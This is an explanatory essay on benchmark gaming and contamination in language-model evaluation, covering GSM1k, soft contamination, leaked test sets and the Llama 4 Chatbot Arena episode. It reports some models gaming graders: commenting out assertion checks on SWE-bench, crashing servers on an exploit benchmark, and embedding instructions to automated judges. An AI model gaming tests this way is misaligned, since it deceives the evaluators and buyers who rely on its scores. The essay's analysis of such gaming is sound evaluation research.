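# Benchmark gaming and whether combining evaluation methods makes measures of language models robust

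## What a benchmark score claims, and how optimising for it breaks the claim

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, the tasks range from school arithmetic to fixing faults in real software. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, customers consult them before buying, and policymakers use them to judge what the technology can do. Scores also steer research. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), John Pavlus calls benchmarks the rulers of AI because they both measure models and govern the field. In 2012, for example, a neural network's clear win on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, set off the boom in deep learning.

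Because much depends on benchmark scores, people have reason to raise them, and some ways of raising a score don't improve the underlying ability. This is usually called benchmark gaming, even when it is unintentional. One common remedy is to evaluate a model with several methods. Whether this works depends on how each method produces its score and how that score can be wrong.

### From outputs to a score

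To produce a score, software called a harness feeds each task to the model, supplies any tools the model may use and collects the output. A grader marks each output, and the harness averages the marks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and described each by its phenomenon, task, metric and claim. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the stored one. Exact match was the most common metric in the review. At least in part, 81.3% of the benchmarks used it, while 17.1% used a language model as judge and 13.0% used human ratings.

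A benchmark score of 70% strictly means only that the grader accepted the model's outputs on 70% of the benchmark's questions when the model ran in one particular harness. Readers usually also infer that the model would get about 70% on other questions of the same sort, and then that it has a certain level of a general ability, such as mathematical reasoning.

The US standards institute NIST, in its *New Report* (2026) on statistical models for evaluation, calls performance on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". If a benchmark's 200 questions are a random sample from that population, a score of 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, as an estimate of generalized accuracy. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 64% to 76%. Benchmark accuracy has no uncertainty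 from sampling questions, only from the model's inconsistency between runs. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

A larger sample can't justify the final step, which is inferring a general ability from questions of this sort. That step rests on construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability its makers say it measures. For example, the American exam AIME uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy because students take it without calculators, so a model's high score on AIME problems is poor evidence of how well it handles large numbers. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers often report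 benchmark results as if they were capabilities. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks in the review came with any evidence for construct validity.

Even a well-designed benchmark can lose its validity through contamination, when test questions, answers or close copies of them end up in a model's training data. A model trained on a web page with a maths test and its answer key may reproduce an answer that it could not work out. Bean and colleagues think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower process that needs no leak, in which researchers keep trying to improve scores on a popular benchmark and so retain the techniques that suit it.

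Graders also make mistakes, accepting some bad outputs (false passes) and rejecting some good ones (false rejections). Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, found false passes in the centre's records of models working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug repairs. In at least 0.2% of the records, models had "passed" by commenting out assertion checks, the lines that raise an error when something is wrong. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published by the AI company Anthropic in January 2026, describes a false rejection on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on which models try to reproduce published research. The grader marked "96.12" wrong because the stored answer was "96.124991…". Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 had scored 42% on the benchmark, and it scored 95% after staff repaired the grading and the task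 descriptions and ran it in a less restrictive harness. The 53-point rise can't all be attributed to the grader, since the harness changed as well, but neither score measured the model alone.

### Four methods and their weak points

Evaluators rely mainly on static benchmarks, regression tests, human review and automated judges, but they have few settled rules for using these methods. In 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on draft guidance, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

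A static benchmark has questions and answers that stay fixed once published. Good questions are expensive to write, but after that each run takes only computing time, and anyone can repeat it. The result shows whether a model reaches known answers to known questions, but little about how it got there, and strict matching penalises a valid answer in an unexpected form. The obvious way to game a static benchmark is to train on its questions, or on paraphrases that a search for exact copies will miss. Organisers can prevent this with a private test set, which they withhold from the public and from developers, but outsiders then can't check the questions for errors. NIST has started an evaluation programme on this principle, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

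In software, a regression test checks that something that worked before a change still works after it. For example, a programmer who repairs the login page reruns the tests for the payment page. Coding benchmarks use such tests as graders. On SWE-bench Verified, a repair passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the ones that already passed. AI developers have borrowed the term for testing a new version of a model, or of an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools), on tasks that the old version handled. Anthropic recommends that the pass rate on these tasks be near 100%, so that any drop signals damage. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* advises writing a new test after every incident in live use and keeping it permanently.

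Regression tests run automatically and need few resources, though somebody has to maintain them, and they catch only failures that somebody predicted or has already encountered. A coding agent can game a software test by writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected values. A company can game a version check, perhaps without noticing, by adjusting the new model until it passes the task bank, while its behaviour elsewhere gets worse.

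In human review, ordinary users vote for the better of two answers, or experts inspect the work. Reviewers can notice problems that nobody listed beforehand, such as a patronising tone or code that runs correctly but is hard to maintain. However, the process is slow, expert time is expensive, and reviewers tire and disagree with one another. Few of them check every fact, so a developer can win votes by training a model to sound confident, agreeable and thorough.

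An automated judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models, often using a rubric (a written list of weighted criteria). It costs more than a code check and much less than an expert. Unlike exact match, it can grade essays and conversations. Its scores may change from one run to the next, and Anthropic advises evaluators to calibrate it against human experts. A model can game the judge just by learning the length, layout and phrasing that the judge scores highly. A cruder method is to include instructions to the judge in the output.

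### Goodhart's law

The general form of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation, and each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures that the banks had picked fared worst. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. In a first-person account that a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997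 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional variant requires no misconduct. Anyone who selects for a high score selects partly for ability and partly for whatever else pushed the score up, such as lucky guesses or a mix of topics that happened to suit the model. Let

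score = ability + noise,

where the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with ability, and where both follow a normal distribution across the candidate models. For a model whose score is 10 points above average, the expected advantage in ability is

10 × (variance of ability) / (variance of ability + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A buyer who chooses this model for its 10-point lead over the average should expect it to be only 5 points better, and a new test with independent noise should on average show a lead of 5 points. The shortfall grows with the lead, so it is largest for the models at the top of a table. It is larger still when a developer has picked its entry from many candidates.

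Manheim and Garrabrant say that no proxy short of an exact measure avoids this effect. The buyer can still correct for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of rational agents, treats the regressional variant as the easiest of the four to beat. Its advice is to "just use Bayes", which means shrinking the score towards the average by the right fraction. To do that, the buyer has to know roughly how noisy the test is.

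The example is also mild because, under a normal distribution, a higher score always means a higher expected ability. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. When large errors are common enough, pushing the measure further can stop helping the goal (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or start to harm it (the strong form). For example, a bug that awards full marks to an empty answer creates a very large error, and under heavy optimisation the top-ranked models may be those whose scores benefit from the bug.

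Extremal effects appear when optimisation pushes a score into a range where it no longer relates to what it is meant to measure in the same way. A question set may rank models sensibly while they answer between a third and three quarters of it correctly. Once the best models get nearly everything right, many of the questions they still miss are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key, and models gain the last few points by matching the key's mistakes.

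In the causal variant, somebody raises the proxy by changing something that does not affect the goal. Long answers are often good because a well-informed writer has more to say. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example that a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences, may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Optimising against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better.

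The adversarial variant involves a second party with its own aims, such as the model under test or a developer who wants a place on a leaderboard. In 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models in its experiments as too weak to actively manipulate the proxy. By late 2025 Hamin and Edelman had found something close to such manipulation. On an internal CAISI benchmark that asks models to exploit a known software vulnerability, at least 4.8% of the records showed a model succeeding by crashing the server with a flood of traffic or a similar attack.

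*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the four-category scheme, objects that "adversarial" covers too much and that the original law was not about the regressional effect. The second objection matters in practice for benchmarks, because a buyer can average out noise or correct for it, but a developer who learns of a remedy can change tactics.

### Two hypotheses about combining methods

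The case for combining methods is that those with different weaknesses should be harder to game together than singly, because a trick that works on one often fails on another. Code that recognises its test inputs will pass the test, but a programmer who reads it will see what it does. A charming tone may win votes but won't raise an exact-match score. Anthropic makes this point with the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which every layer has holes but a failure that slips through one may be caught by the next. Kearns argues statistically that many separate measurements of an ability should improve the estimate by the law of large numbers, even if each benchmark has faults. In the worked example above, averaging two equally noisy scores raises the expected advantage from one half to two thirds of the observed lead, so a 10-point lead in the average implies an advantage of about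 6.7 points, provided the noise in the two scores is independent.

Under the rival hypothesis, that proviso does not hold, and the methods may also share weaknesses. Calibrating an automated judge against human reviewers may give it their preference for confident prose as well as their good judgement. Using several judges does not necessarily fix this. CAISI uses three different reviewer models to search its records for cheating and pools their scores (NIST, 2025), but models trained on similar text could overlook the same things.

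The second complaint is that evaluators who combine methods must still reach a decision, and developers can optimise for whatever determines it. If evaluators add the graders' marks into a weighted total, a developer can work on whichever component is easiest to raise. Requiring every grader to pass the output stops high marks on one component from offsetting low marks on another, but it also lets one grader's wrongful rejection fail good work. Manheim and Garrabrant set out their theory for a single metric and remark in a footnote that using several "follows similar dynamics".

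When one measure has already failed, the first hypothesis predicts that a second method applied to the same outputs will give a different result, clear enough to act on. The rival hypothesis predicts that the second method will accept the same bad outputs, or that developers will already be tuning their models to the combination of methods.

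## Grade-school arithmetic: testing for memorised questions with a fresh copy

In 2021, OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 math word problems, 1,319 of which form the test set. In a typical problem, James writes a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. The answer, 624, takes only basic arithmetic. By June 2024, the best models scored over 95%. The questions and answers had been on the web for almost three years by then, so contamination may have raised some of these scores.

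### A matched copy

To check for this, Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI commissioned a second test, GSM1k, with 1,205 problems that no model could have seen (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). A model should do about as well on GSM1k as on the original if it has learned the arithmetic, and worse if it has memorised answers. This only works if the two sets are equally hard, so the team put most of its effort into matching them.

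For each new problem, an annotator looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote one that needed a set number of steps, so that both sets would have the same mix of short and long problems. Annotators were not allowed to use chatbots. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. After a final audit, 1,375 of 2,108 drafts were left. Large numbers are harder for models, and the new answers were slightly larger than the old ones, so the team discarded more problems until the answer sizes matched. The team paid the annotators about $180,000 in total.

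The team then checked how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. Nineteen annotators looked at groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Fourteen other annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models too old to have trained on GSM8K scored about the same on both sets, but this check is weak because one of them, GPT-2, solved under 1% of either set.

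### Who dropped, and by how much

Zhang and colleagues ran about 60 models on both sets with the same prompt. The table shows scores for some of these models in percent, and the drop in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
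| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |

Models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on the copy at almost every size and version, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models, which were the strongest at the time, barely dropped or did better.

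The patterns by model family are more reliable than the figures for single models. For a model that solves about 75% of each set, the standard error of the difference is roughly 1.7 points, so a drop of less than about 3.4 points could easily be chance. The results also depend on the prompt. When the team changed the worked examples and the answer format, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while that of one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's score on GSM8K itself rose from 18.7% to 76.0%, probably because the grader rejects answers in the wrong format. The model had scored 3.1 points higher on the copy than on GSM8K, but after the change it scored 6.4 points lower.

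A drop does not show why a model did better on the old questions, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether memory was the cause by measuring how likely each model was to produce the GSM8K test questions. They added up the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each successive piece of text in a question, then divided by the question's length in characters. A high result means that the wording is predictable to the model, as it would be if the model had trained on the question. Across models, the rank correlation between this figure and the drop was 0.36 (p = 0.03), on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one.

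So memorisation seems to explain part of the drops, but there are large exceptions. The questions were least predictable for Mixtral 8x22B and most predictable for its instruction-tuned version, yet the two models' scores dropped by similar amounts. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although the questions were fairly unpredictable for it. Its developers had trained it with a reward model on synthetic data, and that training may have passed on the reasoning for GSM8K problems without including the problems themselves. Developers can also cause a drop by collecting training problems that resemble the benchmark, or by saving many versions of a model and releasing the one with the best GSM8K score. Releasing the best scorer is another case of the regressional effect, because part of its lead is luck.

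Zhang and colleagues considered two reasons why the strongest models dropped so little. Their developers may have filtered the training data better, or the models may have learned enough arithmetic that having seen the test made no difference. They leaned towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only model in its family with no sign of a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If this is right, a small gap is weak evidence that the training data was clean, but it does mean that the score was roughly accurate, which is what a buyer needs to know. Even models with large gaps could solve some new problems, and Phi-2 solved half of them.

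### How test questions get into training data

The simplest way for test questions to enter a model's training data is for a crawler to copy the files in which the benchmark's makers published them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) also mentions blog posts, teaching materials, written-up solutions, and collections of sample questions and answers for instruction tuning, as well as developers who include the test on purpose. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points to two routes through other models: synthetic variants of the questions, and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. If the model that produced the outputs has learned the benchmark questions, the outputs can carry them into the new model's training data even though nobody copied the test.

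Developers usually filter such material out by searching for matching text. OpenAI searched for runs of 13 words that also appeared in a benchmark for GPT-3, and for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. These searches can miss rephrased problems and solutions to the same task that use different variable names.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", examples worded differently from a test question but close enough that learning to solve one is sufficient to solve the other. They converted 260 gigabytes of text into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings near each other, and had a language model judge the nearest matches to each test question. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems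 in the programming benchmark CodeForces and for all of those in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Because the model judged hundreds of candidates per question, even a small error rate could produce a false match for every question. The team had a stronger model recheck the matches, but the 100% figure still calls for some caution.

No published filter the team tested removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Careful developers can also miss exact copies. One of Olmo 3's training sets contained at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since corrected this.

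Semantic duplicates also raise scores on questions that have no duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it improved as much on the other half as on the half with duplicates. In a more realistic test, they mixed in four duplicates of each chosen puzzle per 10,000 training examples, the rate they had estimated from Olmo's data. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the puzzles without duplicates than the same models trained without any duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

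The training seems to have taught the models to do MuSR puzzles rather than to reason better in general, since Olmo 3 did not improve on a related set of detective puzzles. That comparison is weak because the model scored close to chance on the detective puzzles before the training. Training on MBPP duplicates did improve results on another Python benchmark, raising the HumanEval score from 55% to 67%.

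A fresh copy like GSM1k can detect memory of particular questions but not narrow practice on one type of question. Its problems are so close in style to GSM8K's that people could hardly tell them apart, so a model that has practised on thousands of imitation GSM8K problems should do equally well on both.

### Models that write out the test

In November 2026, researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR reported more direct evidence in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They tested four public base models, models that have been through the first and largest stage of training but not the later tuning for conversation. Researchers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples and one test question, then stopping it once it has answered. This team removed the stopping rule on 20 benchmarks and read what the models wrote after answering.

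Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write the next questions in the test, in order, with the correct answers. It also reproduced the typo "examble" from one HumanEval problem. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options and the stored answer. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing. By this rule, ERNIE leaked 80.1% of the GSM8K test set, and the other three models leaked between 0.8% and 5.1%. On HumanEval, the rates were 96.3% for ERNIE, 73.8% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base, 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% for Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base.

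Matches this long are unlikely to be coincidence, except in WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model can write the second from the first. All four models "leaked" 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but the researchers do not count this as evidence of memorisation.

They then rescored each model with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. MiMo lost 5.0 points, and the other two lost 1.5 or less.

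This adjustment overstates the damage, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. The adjustment lowers ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions could still count towards that score. ERNIE answered about 86% of the questions it did not recite correctly (17.2 divided by 19.9), against about 92% of those it did. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figures are about 50% for the questions it did not recite and 76% for those it did. ERNIE's original GPQA score of 59% was well above its rivals' 48% to 51%, but its score on the questions it did not recite was level with theirs. Leakage therefore seems to have added little on school arithmetic, which ERNIE could mostly do anyway, and a good deal on harder science. The comparison is rough, since the recited questions may have been easier and the others may also have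 been in the training data.

That last possibility applies to every model in the study. The probe finds only what a model recites word for word after one kind of prompt, so a leak rate of zero does not show that the training data was clean. The title's claim that leakage is accelerating is less well supported than the leak rates, because the researchers tested each base model only once. Their evidence of change over time comes from agents. When they asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for harmonising a melody, it included the permitted range of each voice, which appeared only in the hidden tests. An automated judge found similar statements on 9 of 63 tasks that Kimi K3.1 Pro worked on normally, and on 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

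### What secrecy can prevent

Zhang and colleagues at first kept GSM1k private, because an unpublished test can't enter the training data in these ways. But to test a commercial model, they had to send the questions to the company that runs it and rely on the company not to train on them. They set some extra problems aside in case it did.

In *Benchmark Contamination* (August 2026), Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato classify contamination into five types by the safeguard each one defeats. They conclude that a private test set prevents only the first type.

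| Type | What reaches the model | Safeguard it defeats | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question, verbatim or reworded | None of those below | Withholding the test |
| Derivative | The document from which somebody wrote the question | Withholding the test | Questions that combine several sources |
| Temporal | A later event that settled the answer | Control over sources | Questions still unresolved when training ended |
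| Distributional | Many problems of the same pattern | Writing new questions | Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details |
| Acquired | The answer, which the model finds during the test | All control over training data | Isolating the model and reading its records |

If the makers of a medical benchmark write its questions from published case reports, the benchmark can have the derivative type of contamination even if they keep the questions secret, because a model may have read the reports. GSM1k is new and private, which rules out the direct type but not the distributional one. Angulo and colleagues classify the soft contamination in Olmo 3 as distributional. This fits cases such as the MBPP tasks, since programmers would have written thousands of similar functions even if nobody had published the benchmark.

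Few developers say which of these problems they have dealt with. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. Of the 38 documents in the results, 5% fully described their controls on direct contamination, and none covered all five types. These rates are approximate because the coders often disagreed, especially on whether the acquired type applied to a document.

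If secrecy worked well against gaming, private benchmarks might be expected to stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, looked for such a difference among 60 language-model benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are near the highest score that anyone has reached. Their index compares the best score with the fifth best:

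R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²).

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. By this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and a regression controlling for age and size also found no reliable effect of privacy. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated.

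The count of 29 depends on an unusual choice in how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. If the best model scores 95% on a test the size of GSM8K and the fifth best scores 93%, the index is about 0.01 with all 1,319 questions and about 0.88 with the square root. When they switched to the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although their order changed little.

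Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is a more serious weakness for the question of secrecy. If 50% of public benchmarks saturate and secrecy cuts that rate to 25%, at least two of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about 26% of the time. The study provides no evidence that secrecy keeps a benchmark useful, but it could easily have missed a substantial benefit.

Fast saturation also doesn't show that anyone gamed a benchmark. Models may bunch near the top because they have mastered the task, which Akhtar and colleagues regard as a good outcome, or because the test has too few questions to separate them. GPT-4o scored 93% both on GSM8K and on problems it could not have seen, so its high score reflected real skill at school arithmetic. Gaming can even make a benchmark look less saturated. If only one developer trains on the test, its model pulls ahead and the gap between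 the top scores widens.

### When scores fall but rankings hold

An earlier test of the same idea had more reassuring results. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. It took new images from the original sources and repeated the original selection and labelling steps. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

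If years of tuning to the old test had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had built on the most rounds of tuning. In fact they lost the least, and the models finished in nearly the same order as before. On CIFAR-10 the relationship was approximately

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7.

Two models scoring 90% and 95% on the old test would therefore score about 79% and 88% on the new one, and the gap between them would grow from 5 points to more than 8.

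Recht and colleagues traced the drop to slightly harder images. ImageNet's makers had asked online workers which pictures showed a given object. Recht and colleagues repeated this step and made three test sets from one pool of correctly labelled pictures. On the set whose pictures 73% of workers had selected on average, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. It was 3.2 points lower at 85% and 2.1 points higher at 93%. A drop on a fresh copy can therefore come entirely from a difference in difficulty that the copy's makers did not notice. The second method adds this fault, which is why the timed human trials matter to the case for GSM1k.

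The image results are evidence against one kind of gaming, in which researchers reuse a test until their methods fit its quirks. They can't rule out a loss that affects all models equally. They also have little bearing on leaked questions, because image researchers mostly trained on a fixed set of pictures separate from the test, while developers of language models train on whatever they can gather. The models' ranking mostly held on GSM1k too, but Math-Shepherd was 2.4 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus on GSM8K and 7.0 points behind it on the new problems.

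## Chatbot Arena: how private testing raised scores based on human votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can compare language models for free. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and several other universities opened it in May 2023. Visitors write their own prompts, so there are no fixed questions that could leak into training data. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a comparison, or "battle", works. A visitor types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models, A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, they tie or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't sway it.

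Visitors write their own prompts, so a developer can't collect the test in advance, as it could with GSM8K. Votes can also reward qualities that exact-match scoring doesn't measure, such as a clear explanation. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper by the site's makers, analysed the prompts and votes to check their quality and found that visitors' votes agreed well with expert ratings, as AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards* notes.

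### From votes to ratings

The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sport and online gaming. Each language model gets a rating R, and the predicted chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

If A's rating is 100 points higher than B's, A's predicted chance of winning a vote is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. The weaker model therefore wins more than a third of the votes, leaving ties aside. Software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the gaps between ratings matter, since adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change the predictions.

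The method can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. It also assumes that the questions stay roughly the same over time and that the published votes are a fair sample of what voters think of each model. A developer who tries several versions and publishes only the best result violates the second assumption.

### The Llama 4 episode

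In April 2025, Meta released the language models Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick quickly took second place on the Arena, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Meta's announcement, which Willison reproduces in *Llama 4*, attributed the rating of 1417 to "an experimental chat version".

The version of Maverick that people could download was different from the ranked one. The site's operators, then called LMArena, wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Meta cheated on AI benchmarks*). The released version came 32nd when it entered the ranking.

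The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks. This also misleads a buyer who checks several benchmarks, because each score can be accurate even though no single model achieved them all. A buyer who sees a high maths score and a high Arena rating under one product name will naturally assume that one model produced both.

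### What voters reward, and what style control removes

Like other human reviewers, visitors rarely check every fact, so length, headings, bullet points and a friendly, agreeable tone can win votes. Gizmodo describes the experimental Maverick as chattier than usual. LMArena acknowledged that "style and model response tone was an important factor", according to Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*. A company that relies on user approval to decide whether to release a model also risks rewarding style over accuracy.

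The operators' statistical remedy, called style control, adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model. In place of the plain gap between two ratings, the formula uses

R_A − R_B + w × (difference in length) + v × (difference in formatting).

The software uses the votes to estimate the ratings and the weights w and v together. Suppose the longer answer wins 55% of votes between two models that would otherwise tie. That win rate corresponds to a gap of about 35 points, which style control attributes to length instead of to the model with the longer answers. Evaluators make a similar length correction for automated judges.

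With style control switched on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The experimental and released versions were 30 places apart, so the correction seems to have removed only part of the advantage, although places are a rough measure and the two versions may have differed in more than style. Style control can adjust only for features that somebody has decided to count, so if nobody counts flattery, jokes or a confident tone, their effect stays in the rating.

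Style control can also overcorrect, because some longer answers are better. Votes alone can't fully show whether people preferred an answer for its content or its length, so a model that wins votes with more complete answers may score too low.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the Arena before the experimental Maverick appeared in second place. Researchers at Cohere, an AI company whose models also compete on the Arena, co-wrote the paper.

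To find private variants, the team sampled 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. The Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so these questions did not affect the ratings. On the main leaderboard, the team found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but only one from the start-up Reka and none from academic labs. Another 16 Meta variants were on the leaderboard for models that read images. The counts are approximate because they rely on the models' answers, and they cover a period when Meta was preparing a release.

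A developer could see the ratings of all its private variants, choose one and leave the others unpublished. *The Leaderboard Illusion* calls this selective disclosure. Because of the regressional effect, it raises the published rating even if all the variants are equally good, by an amount that depends on how noisy the ratings are. When two models are evenly matched, the standard error of a rating is roughly

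347 / √(number of votes).

The formula gives about 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6.3 points for 3,000. It slightly understates the uncertainty. For 27,189 votes, it would give a 95% margin of about ± 4, but the top model in September 2026, Claude Fable 5, had a rating of 1507 ± 5 from that many votes, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking report from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the top score among 10 equally good variants will be on average 1.54 standard errors above their true rating, and the top score among 27 will be 2.00 above. A single variant gains nothing on average, because its error is as likely to lower its score as to raise it.

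| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess with 1,000 votes each | Expected excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |

These gains are far below the 100 points that many people remember from the study. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in its summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in its detailed account. With thousands of votes per variant, luck alone can't produce either figure. The simulated variants also differed in their true ratings, so the gain from choosing the best one was partly real and partly luck. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require their ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require about 27.

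The operators disputed this assumption in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, objecting that the original simulation used an arbitrary spread and had nothing to do with actual Arena results. Their own simulation, which started from real Arena data and used identical variants, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The approximate formula in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives about 18 points for the same case, and the exact expected maximum is about 14. The two sides therefore roughly agree on how much luck raises the top score, but disagree about how to treat real differences between variants.

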